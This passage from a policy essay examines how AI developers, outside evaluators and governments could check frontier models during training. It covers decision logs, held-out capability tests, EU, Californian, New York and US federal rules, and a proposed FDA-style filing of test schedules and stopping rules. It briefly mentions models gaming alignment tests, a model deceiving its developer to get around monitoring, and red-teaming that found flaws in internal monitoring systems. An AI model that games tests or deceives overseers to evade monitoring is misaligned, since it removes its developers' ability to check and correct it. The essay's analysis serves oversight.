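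Another approach is to keep a decision log. The developer sees everything but must record each test, its result and the response, and outsiders read the record. Outsiders could learn from a complete log, for instance, that testers had repeated a failed test until the model passed. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo its records of training interventions, so this approach is already close to being used in practice.

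A log can't prevent a developer from training to the test, and its value depends on how complete it is. Software can record every test automatically, but not an engineer's reason for adding a dataset. Apollo also admits that nobody yet knows how much repair is too much, so a reader who finds forty interventions in a log can't tell whether the developer was careful or hid forty problems.

| Answer | What it protects against | Where it fails |
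|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Repairs that only work on known tests | The supply of unseen tasks runs out |
| Delay before publication | Criminals exploiting a flaw before the developer fixes it | The developer can train away the evidence |
| Delay before the training team sees details | Training on the outsiders' tests | Repairs take longer |
| Decision logs | Unreported tests and repeated attempts | Readers must judge which repairs were genuine |

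For capabilities, combining logs with held-out tests seems the best of these options. Logging takes few resources and can cover the whole run, while outside testers can save their unseen tasks for the few checks where the developer most wants approval to continue. Testers can also try to restore a removed ability by fine-tuning the model. Good behaviour is much harder to check, because no equivalent procedure reveals what a model would do in a situation it treated as unmonitored.

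Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside verification can work well yet, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could check, and because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests. She worries that the public would have to rely on evaluators' private judgement. This concern is weaker for a capability threshold, because outside evaluators can at least publish the number of attempts and successes without disclosing how the developer trained the model.

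### Secrets, expertise and delay

Developers' main objection to this access is that it exposes trade secrets. Apollo's July proposal separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a new algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering an algorithm, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements. The developer can also start by giving access to an old run, whose secrets matter less, or to the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

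The secrecy objection has some force, because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators avoid part of this risk when they work on the developer's laptops in the developer's offices, as METR does at Anthropic. Checkpoint tests avoid more of it, because outsiders can measure a success rate without learning anything about the training method. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse capability tests, though it is a reason to restrict data inspections.

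Expertise is also scarce. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo's pilot takes six people four months. But small teams have found problems. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from another research group, also found vulnerabilities. Apollo argues that an evaluator working with several developers can spread the cost of specialists that no single company would hire, although this means that one group's blind spot could affect the whole industry. The money from Anthropic and Accenture may increase the supply of experts, though Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI.

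Apollo responds to worries about delay by saying that its assessments can run alongside training, whereas a test just before release holds up the product. This is right for a review meant to improve the next run, but it doesn't work for a decision about the current one. If outsiders took six weeks to report on the day-50 checkpoint in the example run, their result would arrive on day 92, which is 39 days after the model crossed the capability threshold. The developer would have to either wait for the result or decide without it.

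Outsiders who prepare a fixed set of capability tests in advance could have results within a day or two of each checkpoint, soon enough to influence whether training continues. Data inspections and process reviews take longer, but the run can continue during them unless the test results are alarming.

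## What laws and governments ask for during training

Governments now have some authority over AI models still in training, but they mostly ask for notices and written policies rather than test results. The European Union comes closest to regulating interim evaluation, because developers that sign its code of practice must tell a regulator at what points they will test. California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which can cover a model before its release. Most other duties begin when the developer releases the model. None of these rules sets a date for a test during training, a number of attempts, or a score at which training must stop.

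| Rule | Trigger | Before release | At release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission; under the code, a risk framework for its AI Office and lighter evaluations at points the developer chooses | Full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
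| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published framework; summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services | Published transparency report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Published framework; disclosure statement to a new state office | Published transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
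| US executive order, June 2026 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Nothing further | None |

### The European notice and trigger points

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level or of learning that it will. If the example run used 5 × 10^26 operations, it would pass the level on day 2, but the developer would know this when it planned the run and would have to give notice then. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission learns that a large run is coming but not how the developer will test the model.

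The Act also requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but doesn't specify when. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, is more detailed. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory has four weeks from the notice to adopt a risk framework, which it then sends to the AI Office. The framework must describe and justify the trigger points for lighter evaluations over the model's life. The AI Office can therefore receive something close to a test schedule while training is still under way.

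The schedule may require little, since the developer chooses the trigger points and the lighter evaluations can be automated tests that fall short of the code's standard for a full assessment. The chapter also allows signatories to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. This goes further than most company policies, but it still leaves the judgement to the company that wants to continue.

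These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and in 2025 Meta declined while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could punish poor testing of a model that never left the company.

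### Internal use and incidents under state law

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover the developer in the example run from the first day, although the run would not pass that total until day 20. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they review risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", though the law does not define "extensively".

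A large developer must also comply with its own framework. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation but add that it is legally unclear what would count as one. Under this rule, a promise to test after every doubling of compute could become a legal duty, so a company's lawyers will probably prefer a promise to test "as appropriate", which would create almost no duty. The developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly.

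The only regular reports that reach the state before release concern internal use. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. If nobody used the model in the example run for other work before day 100, the developer would have no internal use to assess, and the model could cross the capability threshold on day 53 without the developer telling the state. If staff did use the model and the developer sent a summary on day 52, the next could come as late as day 143 on the three-month schedule.

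SB 53 sets shorter deadlines for incident reports, which are due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An alarming test score does not count as a critical safety incident, and neither does the theft of a checkpoint, unless the theft leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers should report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. That part of the definition is the most likely to apply during training.

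The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is not yet in force. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must also file disclosure statements and help fund the office that oversees them, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

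That office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may prove to be the more important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The department might be able to ask for more information about testing during training without a new statute, though nobody has tried this yet.

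Both states require developers to publish their reports at release, summarising the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. In the EU, by contrast, disclosures go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Publication lets anyone criticise a report, but it also gives the developer more reason to leave things out. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

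### Federal access before release

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told companies to report their plans for training the most powerful models. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on any such training run planned within the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts, and the rule never took effect.

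On 2 June 2026, the White House issued the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

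The access period is too short to help with interim evaluation. If the developer in the example run planned to give its model to partners on day 110, government testers would get it on day 80 at the earliest, 27 days after the model crossed the capability threshold. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. With 90 days, access could have started as early as day 20. The government could still get involved sooner, but only if the developer chose to inquire about the model while it was under development.

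The order is less voluntary in practice than in its wording. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form". Ten days after the order appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026), describes the result as de facto licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot check what the administration asks of developers during training. A company that fears a sudden forced withdrawal has a reason to cooperate early, but it cannot plan its tests to meet a standard it has not seen.

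### Accords and proposed laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence refers to training more directly. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but the president called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

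*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will write its own standards and could include a schedule of tests during training.

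Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to go further. His November essay is based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block internal training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

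Amodei's first principle would move the duty to the start of the run, when there is no model to test, so the assessment could only be a forecast and a plan for checking it. The power to block training is a much bigger step. Amodei would limit it with a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Developers now lack such a process. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

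The essay is an outline rather than a bill, and its prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the president to veto whatever they pass. Another interviewee, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

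The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is so far a list of aims, none of which specifies testing during training.

### What drug companies file before a trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the trial protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and normally has to wait 30 days before treating anyone. The protocol sets out the doses, the measurements and the safety monitoring. For a large trial, it also gives the main analysis and any rules for stopping early. The detailed statistical plan often comes later, but before the people who write it can see which treatment is doing better. The FDA can put the trial on hold if the risk to patients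 is unreasonable, or if the design of a larger trial clearly cannot meet its aims.

The company can change the protocol, but it has to file the change first. If a change removes an immediate hazard to patients, the company can make it at once and report it afterwards.

No AI law requires an equivalent. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) makes the fullest proposal for one. It starts from a promise sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate. Belfield suggests that they share the expected dates of the run, its compute, a description of the data, the location and ownership of the computing cluster, and the security measures. They would also share how capable they expect the model to be, whether it will approach a risk threshold, how they will monitor it during training,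 and which internal and external teams will test it, with what resources and for how long.

Much of this list is useful because a reader can compare the items with one another. Compute, data and training time together suggest how capable a model should be. If a company files plans for a run ten times larger than its last but expects no new abilities, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

Belfield says much less about how the developer will decide whether to continue. A filing modelled on a trial protocol would also have to specify this. For the example run, the filing might look like this:

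| Part of the filing | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Expected success rate at each look, and the day on which the developer expects the model to reach 2% |
| Schedule | Tests on days 6, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, with an extra test on the day a new forecast puts the 2% crossing |
| Method | 300 attempts per look, with the token limit, tools and fine-tuning that testers will use |
| Decision rule | Clear the checkpoint if at most one attempt succeeds; otherwise make 1,000 new attempts and clear it if at most 11 succeed |
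| Response | Pause at 22 or more successes in the first 300 attempts; name the person who can restart the run |
| Deadline | Results within two days of each checkpoint |
| Changes | Record each change and the reason for it, and retest an earlier checkpoint with the new method |

The developer could file a cryptographic hash of the dangerous tasks, a short code calculated from their text. If anyone later swapped a hard task for an easier one, the new hash would not match the one on file. The filing should not contain the tasks themselves, because they could leak to attackers or end up in training data.

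### Whether to require a filing

The main reason to require a filing is to record the rule where the developer could not quietly change it. Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when investigators began to register their main outcome in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later trials. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain all of the difference, but it removed an easy way to find a good result. An AI developer has a similar temptation if it can run a test with four different prompts and report the lowest score.

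Filing also gives other people time to prepare. Belfield points out that evaluators can plan their staffing if they know when training will end. For interim tests, they also need to know the checkpoint dates.

Belfield thinks the burden would be small, since companies already hold the information and the paperwork would cost a tiny fraction of what the run does. He is probably right about the cost of writing the plan, but following it would be harder. Developers run many small experiments, change their data partway through, and add stages of reinforcement learning that they had not planned, and they may have to replace a faulty test. They would need to be able to amend the filing or it would soon be useless, but it would protect nobody unless they had to explain their changes. The FDA's approach seems about right. It requires changes to be filed before they are made, unless they make things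 safer immediately. Under a similar rule, a developer could add a test or pause at any time, but would have to file before removing a test or raising a threshold.

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing training information than against filing it with a regulator. Competitors can infer from training dates and compute when a model will appear and roughly how good it will be, and details of a cluster's security could help a thief. Belfield would publish a limited version of such items and give the rest only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. He argues that this should not raise the competition concerns that private exchanges among rivals might. Similarly, the FDA normally keeps a drug application confidential, while a public registry carries a short description of the trial. California has exempted the internal-use summaries it receives from public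 records requests and restricts which officials can see them. A government office that held every leading developer's plans would still be an attractive target for spies, which is a reason to keep security details out of the filing unless the regulator needs them.

The hardest objection is that regulators may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. The FDA has many reviewers and decades of earlier trials to compare with a new protocol. California sends its summaries to an emergency-management agency, and SB 53 requires that agency to protect them but doesn't require anyone to evaluate them. Regulators may also lack independence. The federal government's centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

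Some parts of a plan are easy to judge. Suppose a developer proposes 30 attempts per look and will continue training if all of them fail. A reviewer can calculate that a model at the 2% alert threshold would pass 55% of the time, and can ask for more attempts without knowing how the developer trains its models. A reviewer can also see that a two-day deadline is missing, or that the person who can restart the run is also in charge of it. It is much harder to judge whether the proposed prompts and tools will bring out what the model can do, and a regulator would need its own experienced testers or outside evaluators with access to the checkpoints to do so.

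A filed plan could also be mistaken for official approval. A company could satisfy every item in the table with a poor prompt and then point to its filing after an accident, which is a good reason to keep liability separate, as Amodei proposes. The law would have to require numbers, because if it required only a "description" of testing, companies would file more of the vague, discretionary language already common in their policies.

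A duty to file a plan therefore seems justified before a duty to obtain approval. A regulator could start by checking that each plan is complete, correcting its arithmetic, and later comparing it with what the developer did. The comparison matters because filing a plan doesn't ensure that people follow it. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes or protocols, they found discrepancies in 58. If the regulator could also halt a run, it could at first do so on grounds it is able to judge, such as a missing decision rule or a promised test that the developer didn't carry out.
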